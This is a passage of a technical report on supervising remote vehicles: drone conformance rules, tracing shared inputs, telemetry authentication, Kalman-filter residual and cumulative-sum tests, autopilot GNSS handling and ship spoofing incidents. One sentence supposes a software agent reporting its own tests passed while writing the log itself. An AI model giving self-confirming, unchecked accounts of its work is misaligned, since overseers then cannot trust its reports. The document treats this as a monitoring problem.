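The provider checks first that the drone matches an authorisation, then that the authorisation has been activated, and then that the drone is within its thresholds. A drone still in the air after its authorised time is in breach even if it is where it should be. The provider may also send a preliminary alert as a drone nears the boundary.

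The 5 seconds start at detection, so they don't include the time needed to establish the breach. That time could be long, because the guidance doesn't set a period for measuring the 5 per cent. Over a half-hour flight, 5 per cent is 90 seconds, enough for a drone flying at 15 metres per second to cover 1,350 metres. Over one minute, it is 3 seconds. Anyone who adopts a percentage rule should therefore set the period as well.

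F3548, which EASA's guidance cites as one way to handle flight authorisations, adds a formal record of each flight's state.

| State | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan exists and has no forbidden conflict with other flights | The operator can activate it |
| Activated | The operator has announced the start | The drone must stay inside its volumes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, starts at the wrong time or place, or stops reporting for too long | The service adds volumes where it expects the drone to go and informs nearby services |
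| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan, or has been nonconforming for too long | New volumes replace the plan, and the flight can only end |
| Ended | The operator or the service has closed the flight | The service deletes the plan |

If a gust pushes a drone out of its volume, the service marks the flight nonconforming and tells services with flights nearby, which can reroute them. If the drone returns in time, its flight becomes activated again. If it doesn't, the flight becomes contingent and can't return to an earlier state. This rule stops a system that has been out of control from resuming its mission just because its position looks right again, so it is worth copying for ships and other vehicles. Missing reports also change the flight's state, so the service doesn't treat their absence as normal operation.

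Both schemes allow a plan to change during a flight. EASA's guidance lets a provider update an authorisation, for example so that a drone can hover to avoid something without being in breach. The updated authorisation keeps its number, so a monitor that looks up the plan by number alone could compare the drone with an old version. F3548 avoids this by giving each version of a plan a new identifier.

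F3548 requires operators to plan volumes that contain the drone for at least 95 per cent of total flight time. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, point out that this figure alone is not enough to calculate a collision risk, because it doesn't limit how far the drone strays in the other 5 per cent. A drone that occasionally strayed a kilometre from its line could still meet it. They propose a further requirement on how the drone's positions are distributed, and use a normal distribution for their own calculations. Under that distribution, a drone that stays within 20 metres of its line 95 per cent of the time would be more than 40 metres away only about 0.01 per cent of the time.

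F3548 therefore also includes a service that measures each operator's conformance over many flights, to identify operators whose volumes are routinely too small. The *UFT Final Report*, on a field test by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, listed this service among those that needed further work. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* reports that the first American implementation has run it successfully.

A larger weakness is that the position data usually comes from the drone or its operator. Under EASA's guidance, the service uses the progress that the operator reports or the drone's remote identification signal. F3548 also uses position data from the drone, although regulators may approve other methods, such as having someone watch a drone that is working inside a tunnel. A drone with a false GNSS position can therefore stay in the activated state while it flies somewhere else. EASA's guidance mentions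 systems that detect drones without their cooperation, but as a way of finding other traffic. A supervisor who copies the drone rules can detect signalled departures and silence well, but still needs an independent source of position.

Experience with the European rules is also thin. According to FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light*, the EU had only one U-space area, a limited one, three and a half years after the regulation took effect. FLARM is not a neutral observer, as it sells collision-avoidance equipment and has criticised the system since 2021. In 2026 EASA proposed a lighter category for quiet airspace, where flights would not need prior authorisation (Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*). Comments were due by 12 July. These flights would have no authorised volumes or thresholds, so operators would have to set their own to monitor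 conformance. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation and fairness between operators as key topics for the next edition of F3548, and doesn't mention the source of position data.

### Tracing each source to its inputs

To find independent sources, the operator has to know what each display depends on. The tracing takes five steps:

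1. List every display, alarm and manual check that people will use to judge the system's position or work.
2. Follow each one back to its sensor, through every switch and computer on the way. Check the actual cables and settings, because the manual may describe a different installation.
3. Note its power supply, clock, software and data link.
4. Mark every input that appears more than once.
5. Repeat the tracing for each fallback mode.

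The fourth step would have revealed that the Rosco Poplar relied on a single GPS feed. The Royal Majesty shows why the fifth step matters. Its alarm compared two positions that stopped being independent when the receiver lost the satellites.

The survey boat in the next table has one battery and computer for navigation and a second battery and computer for its survey equipment. It sends telemetry ashore over a single mobile link.

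| Source | Own measurement | What it takes from GNSS | Power and computer | Link to shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | Arrival times of satellite signals | Everything | Navigation | Mobile |
| Satellite compass | Satellite signals at two antennas | Its heading, apart from help by small inertial sensors | Navigation | Mobile |
| Gyrocompass | Direction of north, from the Earth's rotation | Latitude and speed for a small correction | Navigation | Mobile |
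| Speed log | Speed through the water | Nothing | Navigation | Mobile |
| AIS | None | Position, course and speed | Navigation battery, own transmitter | AIS radio |
| Boat's radar | Range and bearing of echoes | Nothing for range and bearing, but its own position when it converts an echo to latitude and longitude | Navigation | Mobile |
| Echo sounder | Depth of water | Nothing for depth, but a position for each sounding | Survey | Mobile |
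| Harbour radar | Range and bearing of the boat | Nothing from the boat | Ashore | Port network |

The boat carries seven sources, but the positions an operator sees on the receiver, the AIS map and the label on each sounding all come from GNSS. If GNSS fails, the boat also loses its satellite compass, but it can still use its gyrocompass and speed log for dead reckoning. The radar and echo sounder detect the coast and seabed around the boat's actual position.

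Settings can change these entries. Bhatti and Humphreys explain that a radar can show the motion of echoes relative to the water, using the compass and speed log, or relative to the ground, using GNSS. In the ground setting, false GNSS data can make land appear to move. Steering can also work with or without GNSS. A simple autopilot that holds a heading needs only a compass, but the track-keeping system that gives it the heading needs GNSS. An operator who doubts the position can order a fixed heading, which removes GNSS from the steering, but the boat will then drift with the current.

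Whether a source is independent depends on the failure. AIS cannot reveal a false GNSS position, but it has its own radio, so it can still show the boat's estimate of its position when the mobile link fails or someone alters the telemetry in transit. The echo sounder does not depend on the navigation computer, but it shares the mobile link. Only the harbour radar is independent of everything on the boat.

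The clock should have its own line in the tracing because it is easy to miss. All the boat's computers take their time from GNSS. If that time were wrong by 10 seconds, an operator comparing the boat's report with the harbour radar would see the two positions 20 metres apart along the boat's line, even if both were correct. If the port also sets its clock by GNSS, false signals over the whole harbour could disturb both clocks.

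Evidence about a software agent can share a source too. If an agent reports that its tests passed and also writes the test log, the log doesn't independently confirm the report. A log from a separate computer that ran the tests itself would be better evidence.

### What a shared input costs

Some simple probabilities show how much a shared input matters. Suppose that GNSS gives the boat a false position on 1 mission in 100. The operator has three displays that all use it, and each has a separate fault of its own on 1 mission in 1,000. The chance that a single display is wrong is:

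0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011, or about 1 in 91

All three are wrong together if GNSS is wrong, or if GNSS is right and all three happen to have faults:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001³ = 0.010, or about 1 in 100

The two extra displays therefore cut the risk by less than a tenth. If the three had separate inputs and the same individual failure rate, the probability of all being wrong at once would be 0.011³, or about 1 in 750,000. Even then, an operator would probably notice, because three separate faults would seldom produce the same wrong position.

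Suppose the harbour radar misses a real error 1 time in 20, perhaps because the boat is behind a moored ship. Adding it to the three displays cuts the chance of an unnoticed false position to 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. A mediocre independent check therefore reduces this risk far more than two extra displays that work almost perfectly.

The same numbers show how much confidence agreement should give. When the three displays agree that the boat is on its line, the chance that GNSS is false stays at about 1 in 100, because they would agree in either case. Suppose that the harbour radar also wrongly disagrees with a correct position 1 time in 20. If it agrees with the report, the chance of a false position is:

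(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0005, or about 1 in 1,900

Independent instruments on the same boat can still depend on the same navigation computer. Suppose the GNSS position is false on 1 mission in 100, and the boat's radar and dead reckoning each miss the error 1 time in 20. Using both would reduce the risk of an undetected false position to 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 40,000. But if the computer that processes their data sends false data on 1 mission in 1,000, the total risk is still about 1 in 1,000, however many instruments feed it. Adding the harbour radar, which doesn't rely on that computer, would lower the risk to about 1 in 20,000.

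Operators seldom know these rates, and the misses may not be independent, since fog or a busy harbour can weaken several checks at once. The conclusion depends only on the shared input failing more often than the separate displays do.

### When the telemetry is false at its origin

Software inside a satellite can forge the satellite's readings, as Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) showed with a NASA simulator in *Silent Subversion*. Operators can't visit a satellite to inspect it, so they have to rely on defences built in before launch and on evidence they collect themselves.

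One defence is to authenticate messages. The sender uses a mathematical function to compute a short tag from the message and a secret key, then sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the tags match, someone with the key produced the message and nobody has changed it since. A counter inside the message lets the receiver reject a valid message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

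How much message authentication achieves depends on where the key is. If the satellite's radio tags every message just before transmission, a forged reading also gets a valid tag. If each sensor has its own key and tags its own readings, another component can't impersonate it, but a sensor with faulty or altered software will still put a valid tag on a wrong reading. Vanlyssel and colleagues discuss checks that a component is running the approved software, records of where each component came from, and a small onboard program that watches the message traffic. They write that small satellites lack the power and processing capacity to authenticate every message. A designer might therefore start by authenticating the few readings operators use to decide on manoeuvres.

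Operators on the ground can also check readings against physics. A solar panel's output falls with the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the Sun. If the reported orientation puts that angle at 60 degrees, the panel should produce half its full power. If the telemetry shows full power, at least one of the two readings is wrong. This check catches faults and careless forgeries, but someone who can calculate the right power can forge that reading too.

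It is therefore better to compare the telemetry with something the ground station measures itself, such as the strength or frequency of the received signal. If a satellite with a directional antenna turns away from the Earth, its signal weakens, whatever orientation it reports. The frequency shifts up as the satellite approaches and down as it recedes, by an amount that depends on its speed. Operators can calculate the expected shift from the reported orbit and compare it with the one they measure.

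In ground-based ranging, a station sends a signal, the satellite's radio returns it, and the station times the round trip to calculate the distance. Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 8 milliseconds puts the satellite about 1,200 kilometres away. A timing error of one microsecond changes the result by about 150 metres. One measurement gives only a distance, but operators can fit an orbit to a series of measurements taken during a pass or to measurements from several stations.

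Ranging doesn't use the satellite's position sensors or telemetry software, but it does rely on the satellite's radio to return the signal. Any extra delay in the radio makes the satellite seem further away. To make it seem closer, the radio would have to reply before the signal arrived, which it can do only if it can predict the signal, so using an unpredictable signal makes this harder. Radar and telescopes on the ground don't need a reply. They can show that a satellite is in the wrong place, but they reveal little about its battery or instruments.

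## Testing the reported position against a prediction

Physics limits where a vehicle can be. A boat that heads east at 2 metres per second for four minutes should end up about 480 metres further east, give or take the current. If its GNSS receiver puts it somewhere else, the fault lies in the receiver, the compass, the speed log or the estimate of the current. The Royal Majesty's 200-metre alarm was a simple version of this check. The check takes little computation, needs nothing from outside the vehicle and works far from land, provided the predicted and reported positions are independent, which they stopped being on that ship.

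### From a prediction to a number

Suppose the survey boat crosses open water, beyond the range of the harbour radar. Every 250 seconds, software ashore takes the last GNSS position and predicts the next one. The compass shows a heading of due east, the log shows 2 metres per second, and the software estimates a current of 0.25 metres per second to the south. The prediction is:

- east: 2 × 250 = 500 m
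- south: 0.25 × 250 = 62.5 m

The boat then reports that it is 530 metres east and 17.5 metres north of where it started. The difference between the reported and predicted positions, called the residual or innovation, is 30 metres east and 80 metres north.

Whether 80 metres is a lot depends on how far off such predictions usually are. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current. If the software's estimate of the current has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, the predicted position has a standard deviation of 50 metres after 250 seconds. A receiver error of 6 metres adds almost nothing, since √(50² + 6²) is 50.4, so 50 metres on each axis is a reasonable round figure.

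Some electronic charts already make this comparison. Bhatti and Humphreys describe systems that let the crew choose how often dead reckoning restarts from a fix and how large a difference sets off an alarm. A fixed alarm distance suits only one interval, and navigators restart dead reckoning anywhere from every three minutes to every hour. With the same uncertainty about the current, the spread in predicted position is 36 metres after three minutes and 720 metres after an hour. A 200-metre alarm would miss fairly large errors at the short interval and go off almost every time at the long one.

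It is better to measure the residual in units of its spread. Dividing each part by 50 metres, squaring and adding gives a single number, q:

q = (30/50)² + (80/50)² = 0.36 + 2.56 = 2.9

When nothing is wrong, q averages 2 and is at least 2.9 in about 23 per cent of tests, so the 80-metre miss is no reason for concern. If the prediction had a north-south spread of only 20 metres, the same miss would give a q of 16.4. A value at least that high occurs by chance about once in 3,600 tests.

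### Where the spread and the current come from

Most navigation software uses a Kalman filter, a calculation that repeats three steps. It predicts the vehicle's state, compares the prediction with a measurement, and corrects the state by part of the difference. The filter also tracks how uncertain its estimates are and uses this to set the size of the correction.

A filter can also use a position measurement to correct its other estimates. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that a drone's position errors are correlated with its errors in speed and angle, so the filter can use one to correct the others. If the boat arrives north of the predicted position, the southward current is probably weaker than estimated, so the filter adjusts its estimate of the current as well.

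| Step | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the state | x⁻ = F x + B u | Move the last estimate forward using heading, speed and current |
| Predict its uncertainty | P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q | Uncertainty grows between fixes |
| Take the residual | r = z − H x⁻ | Reported position minus predicted position |
| Calculate its spread | S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R | Add the receiver's uncertainty to the prediction's |
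| Choose the weight | K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹ | The less certain the prediction, the more the fix counts |
| Correct the estimates | x = x⁻ + K r, and P = (I − K H) P⁻ | Move towards the fix and reduce the uncertainty |

The state x holds four numbers, two for position and two for the current. The vector u is the boat's velocity through the water, from the compass and speed log, and z is the GNSS position. F and B carry the state forward in time, and H picks the position out of the state. P and S are covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each quantity and show how the errors vary together. The designer has to supply Q, which describes how unpredictable the wind and current are, and R, which describes how noisy the receiver is.

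The general form of the test number is q = rᵀ S⁻¹ r, the normalised squared residual. If the two axes have independent errors, it reduces to the sum above.

On a single axis, with a prediction spread of 50 metres and a receiver spread of 6, the weight K is 2,500 / 2,536, or 0.986, so the corrected position moves 98.6 per cent of the way to the fix. This is appropriate when the fix is good, but when it is bad, the next prediction starts almost exactly from a false position. Suppose a fault moves the reported position 250 metres north and leaves it there. The first residual is large, but the next one looks normal, and the alarm clears although the position is still wrong. A monitor can avoid this by keeping a second prediction after any alarm, starting from the last trusted position.

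The Kalman filter suits this job because its residuals are independent of one another when its model is right, which makes it possible to calculate a sound threshold. However, *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) identifies several situations in which another filter gives a better balance between detected faults and false alarms. The Kalman filter is designed to estimate position as accurately as possible, which is different from making faults stand out.

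### Choosing the threshold

If the model is correct and nothing is wrong, q follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each position axis. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of two independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two axes, the threshold formula is short enough to derive here.

The two scaled residuals are a point on a plane, and q is its squared distance from the centre. The probability density at distance s is e^(−s²/2) / 2π, and a thin ring at that distance has area 2πs ds. Adding up all the rings beyond distance a gives the chance that the point lies further out than a:

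∫ₐ^∞ s e^(−s²/2) ds = e^(−a²/2)

Since q = s², the chance that q exceeds a threshold λ is e^(−λ/2). If p is the false alarm probability that the operator will accept on each test, then:

λ = −2 ln(p)

Operators are more likely to know how many false alarms they can tolerate per month than per test. Bhatti and Humphreys calculate p, the probability of a false alarm in one test, by dividing the test interval by the average time between false alarms. With a test every 250 seconds and one false alarm in a 30-day month, p is 250 / 2,592,000, or about 0.0001. The threshold is then 18.5. Its square root is 4.3, so with a spread of 50 metres the alarm sounds when the reported position is more than about 215 metres from the prediction.

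| Tolerated false alarms | p per test | Threshold for q | Miss that sounds the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.0029 | 11.7 | 171 m |
| One a month | 0.0001 | 18.5 | 215 m |
| One a year | 0.000008 | 23.5 | 242 m |

Accepting thirty times as many false alarms only reduces the distance from 215 metres to 171. Halving the spread would reduce it to about 108 metres with no extra false alarms, so improving the estimate of the current helps far more than lowering the threshold. The rate of one false alarm a month is for a single boat, so a centre that supervises thirty boats would get about one a day.

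Bhatti and Humphreys' settings for wind, current and receiver noise give a spread of about 38 metres per axis at this interval, which would put the alarm threshold at about 163 metres.

The alarm sounds when the residual reaches 215 metres, but random error can add to a real error or partly cancel it. A sudden false jump of 215 metres therefore sets off the alarm only slightly more than half the time, and a jump has to be nearly 300 metres for the test to catch it 95 per cent of the time. The sandbank in the harbour lies 200 metres from the survey boat's line, so this test could not protect the boat there, and the boat would have to rely on the harbour radar.

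Testing more often can make a slow drift harder to detect. If the reported position slides sideways at half a metre per second, it moves 12.5 metres in 25 seconds. That is about 1.3 times the spread for that interval, because the receiver's noise at both ends matters over such a short time. In 250 seconds it moves 125 metres, or about 2.5 times the spread for that interval. But a longer interval also gives an error more time to become dangerous before the next test. The best interval therefore depends on the alert limit, the error beyond which continuing is considered hazardous. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated about 250 seconds for a limit of 200 metres, and about 100 minutes for a limit of 3 kilometres.

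The method also works for other numbers of measurements. With the same p, the threshold is about 15 for one measurement and 21 for three. The method needs a formula that predicts the reading. Such formulas exist for position and battery use but seldom for something like a sonar image, where a learned model has to make the prediction.

### Adding up small errors

A test that uses one residual at a time ignores earlier residuals. If the reported position is 50 metres north of the prediction ten times in a row, the pattern is remarkable even though no single miss is. The consistency tests in *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for factor graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (2025), a method for vehicles that combine satellite, inertial and odometer data, mainly target sudden jumps and can likewise miss biases that persist or change slowly.

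The cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, fills this gap. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Each residual is first divided by its spread, which gives a value e. The software then keeps a running total:

C = max(0, previous C + e − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up in the total. When nothing is wrong, the scaled residual e averages zero, so the total tends to fall by k at each test until it reaches zero, where it stays until a residual exceeds k. A steady bias larger than k makes the total climb, and an alarm sounds when it passes a limit h. With k = 0.5 and scaled residuals of 1.3, 0.2, 1.6 and 0.9, the total goes from 0.8 to 0.5, then 1.6, then 2.0.

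The allowance, k, should be half the bias that the operator most wants to detect. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) cites a proof that CUSUM is optimal when the bias is twice k, so a k of 0.5 standard deviations suits a bias of one standard deviation.

The boat needs four totals, because the error could be to the north, south, east or west. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of tests before one total sounds an alarm:

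(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / 2Δ², where Δ = bias − k and b = h + 1.166

The formula first gives h. One false alarm a month is one in 10,368 tests, so each of the four totals may cause a false alarm only once in 41,472 tests. Without a bias, Δ is −0.5, and the formula becomes 2(e^b − b − 1). Setting this equal to 41,472 gives b = 9.94, so h is about 8.8.

The second is to find the delay. For a bias of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5, and the formula gives 2(9.94 − 1), or about 18 tests, which take 75 minutes. As a rough check, the total climbs by 0.5 per test on average and has to reach 8.8, and 8.8/0.5 is also about 18.

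With the same bias, the single-test alarm with a threshold of 18.5 has about a 0.0011 chance of going off at each test, so it would take 940 tests on average, or 2.7 days, to go off. Both methods in the table below give one false alarm a month.

| Bias in each residual | Single test, average delay | Cumulative sum, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m (1 standard deviation) | 940 tests, 2.7 days | 18 tests, 75 minutes |
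| 100 m (2) | 60 tests, 4.2 hours | 6 tests, 27 minutes |
| 200 m (4) | 2 to 3 tests, 10 minutes | 3 tests, 12 minutes |
| 300 m (6) | 1 test, 4 minutes | 2 tests, 8 minutes |

If the receiver is at fault, a bias of 50 metres in every residual means that the reported and actual positions move another 50 metres apart at each test. They are about 900 metres apart by the time the cumulative sum raises the alarm, and would be 47 kilometres apart with the single test. Even the cumulative sum is therefore too slow for a boat near rocks.

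The single test suits large jumps. According to *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014), the two methods become identical when the change is large enough compared with the noise. Its example is a shift of 6.2 standard deviations with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 tests.

There is little reason to choose between the single test and the cumulative sum, since running both makes each only slightly less sensitive. If each may cause one false alarm every two months, the total stays at one a month. The single test then raises an alarm at 223 metres instead of 215, and the cumulative sum takes about 19 tests instead of 18.

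*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) shows the same advantage in real escalator maintenance records, in which breakdowns became more frequent. The cumulative sum supported an alarm by the 16th observation, even with a limit strict enough for only one false alarm in about 3,000. The single-observation chart never gave an alarm, even with a limit loose enough for one in 50. Escalators are very different from ships, but in both cases the problem is a small change that persists.

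### What drone autopilots do with a bad residual

The documentation for PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots for drones and other vehicles, describes this kind of test in detail. Both autopilots use an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter that can handle curved motion. The filter predicts the position from accelerometers and gyroscopes many times a second and compares the prediction with each GNSS reading.

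Each sensor has a gate, a limit measured in standard deviations. PX4 divides the residual by this limit to get a test ratio, and rejects the reading if the ratio is above 1. Ratios should normally stay below 0.5, apart from occasional spikes. An older page, ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, gives values below 0.3 as typical for good sensors.

Rejecting readings protects the vehicle from a brief glitch but does little to inform the operator. One reason is that the gates are too tight to serve as alarms for people. An older listing of PX4's code has gates of 3 standard deviations for several camera-based measurements. On one axis, about 1 good reading in 370 falls outside such a gate, which at five readings a second happens every 74 seconds on average. The filter loses little by skipping one good reading, but an operator who got a message each time would soon ignore the messages.

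ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* also describes how the filter ignores GNSS readings outside the gate but automatically resets its position to GNSS if the disagreement lasts, usually after about 7 seconds. The reset corrects the estimate if GNSS was right and the inertial sensors had drifted, but it makes the vehicle adopt a false position if GNSS was wrong. In both cases the residual and test ratio return to normal, so an operator who looks at the display ten seconds later sees nothing unusual except perhaps a jump in the track.

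This behaviour is a compromise, because small inertial sensors drift quickly and a drone that rejected GNSS for long could end up with an even worse position estimate. ArduPilot has a setting that lets the filter ignore larger GNSS glitches, but inertial and compass errors can then grow further before the reset.

PX4 has two modes for handling GNSS. The default assumes that GNSS is generally reliable, and after a timeout the filter resets to the GNSS position if it has no other source of position. In dead-reckoning mode, the filter avoids this reset while it has another source of position or speed, such as an airspeed sensor. In this mode, a fault in either the GNSS horizontal position or altitude makes the filter reject both. Dead-reckoning mode is better where operators expect spoofing, but only on a vehicle with a sensor that can replace GNSS.

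Neither mode helps if GNSS is already wrong when the vehicle starts up, because the filter has no earlier position to compare it with. According to PX4's documentation, the operator then has to notice the wrong position on the map, turn off GNSS and enter the correct position by hand.

PX4 can also use two GNSS receivers, but only one at a time. It switches when the selected receiver stops sending data or its fix gets worse. As on the Rosco Poplar, a receiver that sends false positions while reporting a good fix would stay selected.

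ArduPilot separately alerts the operator when two of three ratios, for compass, position and speed, stay above a threshold for one second. A message appears at the ground station, and by default a multicopter that is flying itself lands, though operators can choose to receive only the message. ArduPilot's documentation shows a flight in which interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted both position and speed, and the vehicle switched to landing soon after both ratios passed 0.8.

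Requiring two ratios to exceed the threshold prevents many false alarms, but it can miss a false GNSS position. If the reported speed is plausible and the compass agrees with the filter, only one ratio rises. The filter rejects the position, then resets to it some seconds later, and the alert never goes off. A higher threshold lets a faulty vehicle go further before it stops, but ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* page for ground vehicles warns that a lower one can stop the vehicle needlessly during hard turns or on rough ground.

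Some filters weight each position fix instead of accepting or rejecting it. The drone filter in *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (2026) uses recent residuals to update a single number for GNSS reliability, which determines how much weight each fix gets. This makes the response smoother, but it could make a failing receiver even harder for the operator to notice unless the telemetry includes that number.

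On the Marco Polo, the software rejected a faulty receiver and the crew did not understand the consequences. An operator therefore needs a message whenever a rejection lasts more than a few seconds, and another whenever the filter resets its position, giving the size of the jump. The vehicle should also send its raw GNSS position, heading and speed along with the filter's combined estimate. Software ashore can then make its own prediction and run a slower test with a threshold set for human operators.

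### When the assumptions fail

The threshold of 18.5 is only as reliable as the model behind it. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) lists the standard assumptions. The filter's motion and measurement equations must be correct. The errors must average zero, follow normal distributions and be independent from one moment to the next, and their actual spreads must match those used in the filter.

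The last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the real spread is 75 metres and the filter assumes 50. The chance that q exceeds 18.5 rises from 1 in 10,000 to e^(−18.5 / (2 × 1.5²)), or about 1 in 61. False alarms then come about every four hours instead of monthly. An operator would probably respond by raising the threshold or ignoring the alarm, although the fault is in the noise setting. If the filter's spread is too large, there are hardly any false alarms, which looks like good performance, but the test also misses errors it should catch.

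*AC_PrecLand Outlier Rejection Query*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes the first of these problems. A developer's new landing sensor worked, but many of its readings failed the residual test. ArduPilot calculated their expected spread with a fixed formula based on height and turning rate, which gives 12 centimetres at a height of 10 metres when the drone isn't turning. Unlike many others, the developer's sensor did not use a camera, and its readings had a different spread, so the developer wanted the expected spread to be adjustable.

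Operators can check the assumed spread with logs from voyages on which they know the position was right. On these voyages, q should average close to 2. Over 100 tests, which take about seven hours, the average should usually fall between 1.6 and 2.4. If the real spread is 1.5 times the assumed one, the average will be about 4.5.

The log has to include the rejected readings. As Or shows, readings that pass a gate look better than they should, because the gate has removed the largest residuals. With a gate that accepts 95 per cent of good readings, the average q of the accepted ones is 1.7 even when the model is perfect. The effect is much worse when the model is wrong. If the real spread is twice the assumed one, the average of all readings is 8, but the average of the accepted ones is only 2.6, which would suggest that the assumed spread was only about 15 per cent too small. Software that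 tunes itself on accepted readings can make the same mistake and set the noise too low, which tightens the gate and makes it reject more good readings.

The normal distribution is another convenient assumption. Yan, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* that real GNSS errors are often far from normal, which makes fault detection less reliable. Large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, for instance when signals bounce off buildings. If the spread is three times its usual size in 1 test out of 100, a false alarm comes about every 19 hours instead of once a month.

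Yan and colleagues' detector works inside the receiver. It leaves out one satellite at a time, calculates the position from the others, and compares the measured distance to the omitted satellite with the distance that this position implies. The designer can set the threshold from any measured error distribution with a mean of zero. In their tests, the detector found faults about as well as an established method, with a quarter of the computation. They designed it mainly for a single faulty satellite, so it cannot replace the dead-reckoning test when the whole position is false.

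The prediction also has to be independent of the report. On the Royal Majesty, it would have used the same instruments as the report, so the residuals would have stayed close to zero. The test as described would have raised no alarm because it only flags large values of q, but very small values are suspicious too. By chance, q falls below 0.1 in about 1 test in 20, and five times in a row only about once in 3.6 million. PX4's documentation describes a related sign, in which the position and speed ratios go flat when GNSS data stop arriving. An operator can add a second alarm for residuals that stay too small for too long.

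Independence from one moment to the next is the hardest assumption to satisfy at sea, because currents last for hours. If the boat enters a current 0.2 metres per second stronger than predicted, every residual will be off by 50 metres in the same direction, and the cumulative sum will sound an alarm after about 75 minutes although GNSS is working properly. To correct for this, most filters estimate the current from the residuals, but they then also count part of any steady GNSS error as current. With Bhatti and Humphreys' settings, about 40 per cent of such an error would disappear from the residuals. If the reported position drifts at 0.2 metres per second, this would lengthen the cumulative sum's delay from about 11 tests (48 minutes) to 28 (nearly two hours).

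## Slow drift and false satellite signals

A residual test works best when the reported position changes suddenly. If the position drifts at the speed of an ordinary current, the test may take hours to raise an alarm, or never raise one. A failing receiver can cause this drift, as the Rosco Poplar's did, and so can false satellite signals. Most of the interference that ships meet is cruder and makes positions jump, which is easy to see but can still leave a crew without a position.

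### The MSC Antonia

The MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship, was sailing from Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia when it ran aground near the Eliza Shoals on 10 May 2025. Its AIS track had been jumping, and according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025), one reported position was some 80 kilometres inland. The ship was aground for more than five weeks.

Two tracking companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, blamed GPS interference for the grounding of the MSC Antonia. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) quotes a Pole Star vice president who called it jamming but described spoofing, in which a receiver takes fake signals for real ones. He thought it "unsophisticated" compared with other recent attacks. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which warns merchant ships about security threats, said several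 vessels in the Red Sea had reported GPS interference lasting hours.

All these analyses rest on tracking data. MSC, the operator, had not publicly confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* appeared, and no official accident report seems to be public. AIS can show that the ship's receiver gave false positions, but not what the officers saw on their displays or whether they steered by it.

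*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the case for spoofing by comparing the MSC Antonia's track with older data. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier Charmous appeared to jump onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan, and at least 11 nearby ships jumped in the same way at about the same time. The false tracks of that period ran along the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's, to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. A fault in one ship's receiver could not explain this.

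A residual test would catch a jump of 80 kilometres at once. But the alarm only shows that the satellite position is wrong. The crew still has to work out where the ship is from another source, and near a shoal they may have little time to do so.

### How much interference ships meet

Raymaker and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position with a Kalman filter. It flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, on land, or at speeds above 60 knots. It counted an episode only if it had flagged at least 70 per cent of the reports in a half-hour window. It then looked for places where many ships had episodes at the same time.

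The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes. The episodes clustered in 31 areas, and they saw strong evidence of spoofing in 22. Outside reports supported 13 of those, including areas in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. The other nine, among them areas in the Baltic and the Gulf of Mexico, were new. As a check, the researchers ran the software on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged no more than 1 per cent of vessels in any of them.

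Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, also looked for ships that jump together and found recurring events in areas including the Baltic, the Black Sea and Haifa. They warn that gaps in the data and other harmless quirks can still pass such filters where traffic is dense.

These counts are lower bounds and leave out almost all slow drift. The Georgia Tech filter updates itself with every accepted report, so it follows a reported position that drifts from the true one at half a metre per second. The gap between prediction and report never gets near 5 kilometres, however far the ship ends up from its reported position. As a result, nobody knows how common slow deception is.

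Comparing ships' positions is still useful to a remote operations centre. A jump in one ship's position may come from its own receiver, but if the positions of nearby ships jump at the same moment, the cause is almost certainly the signal.

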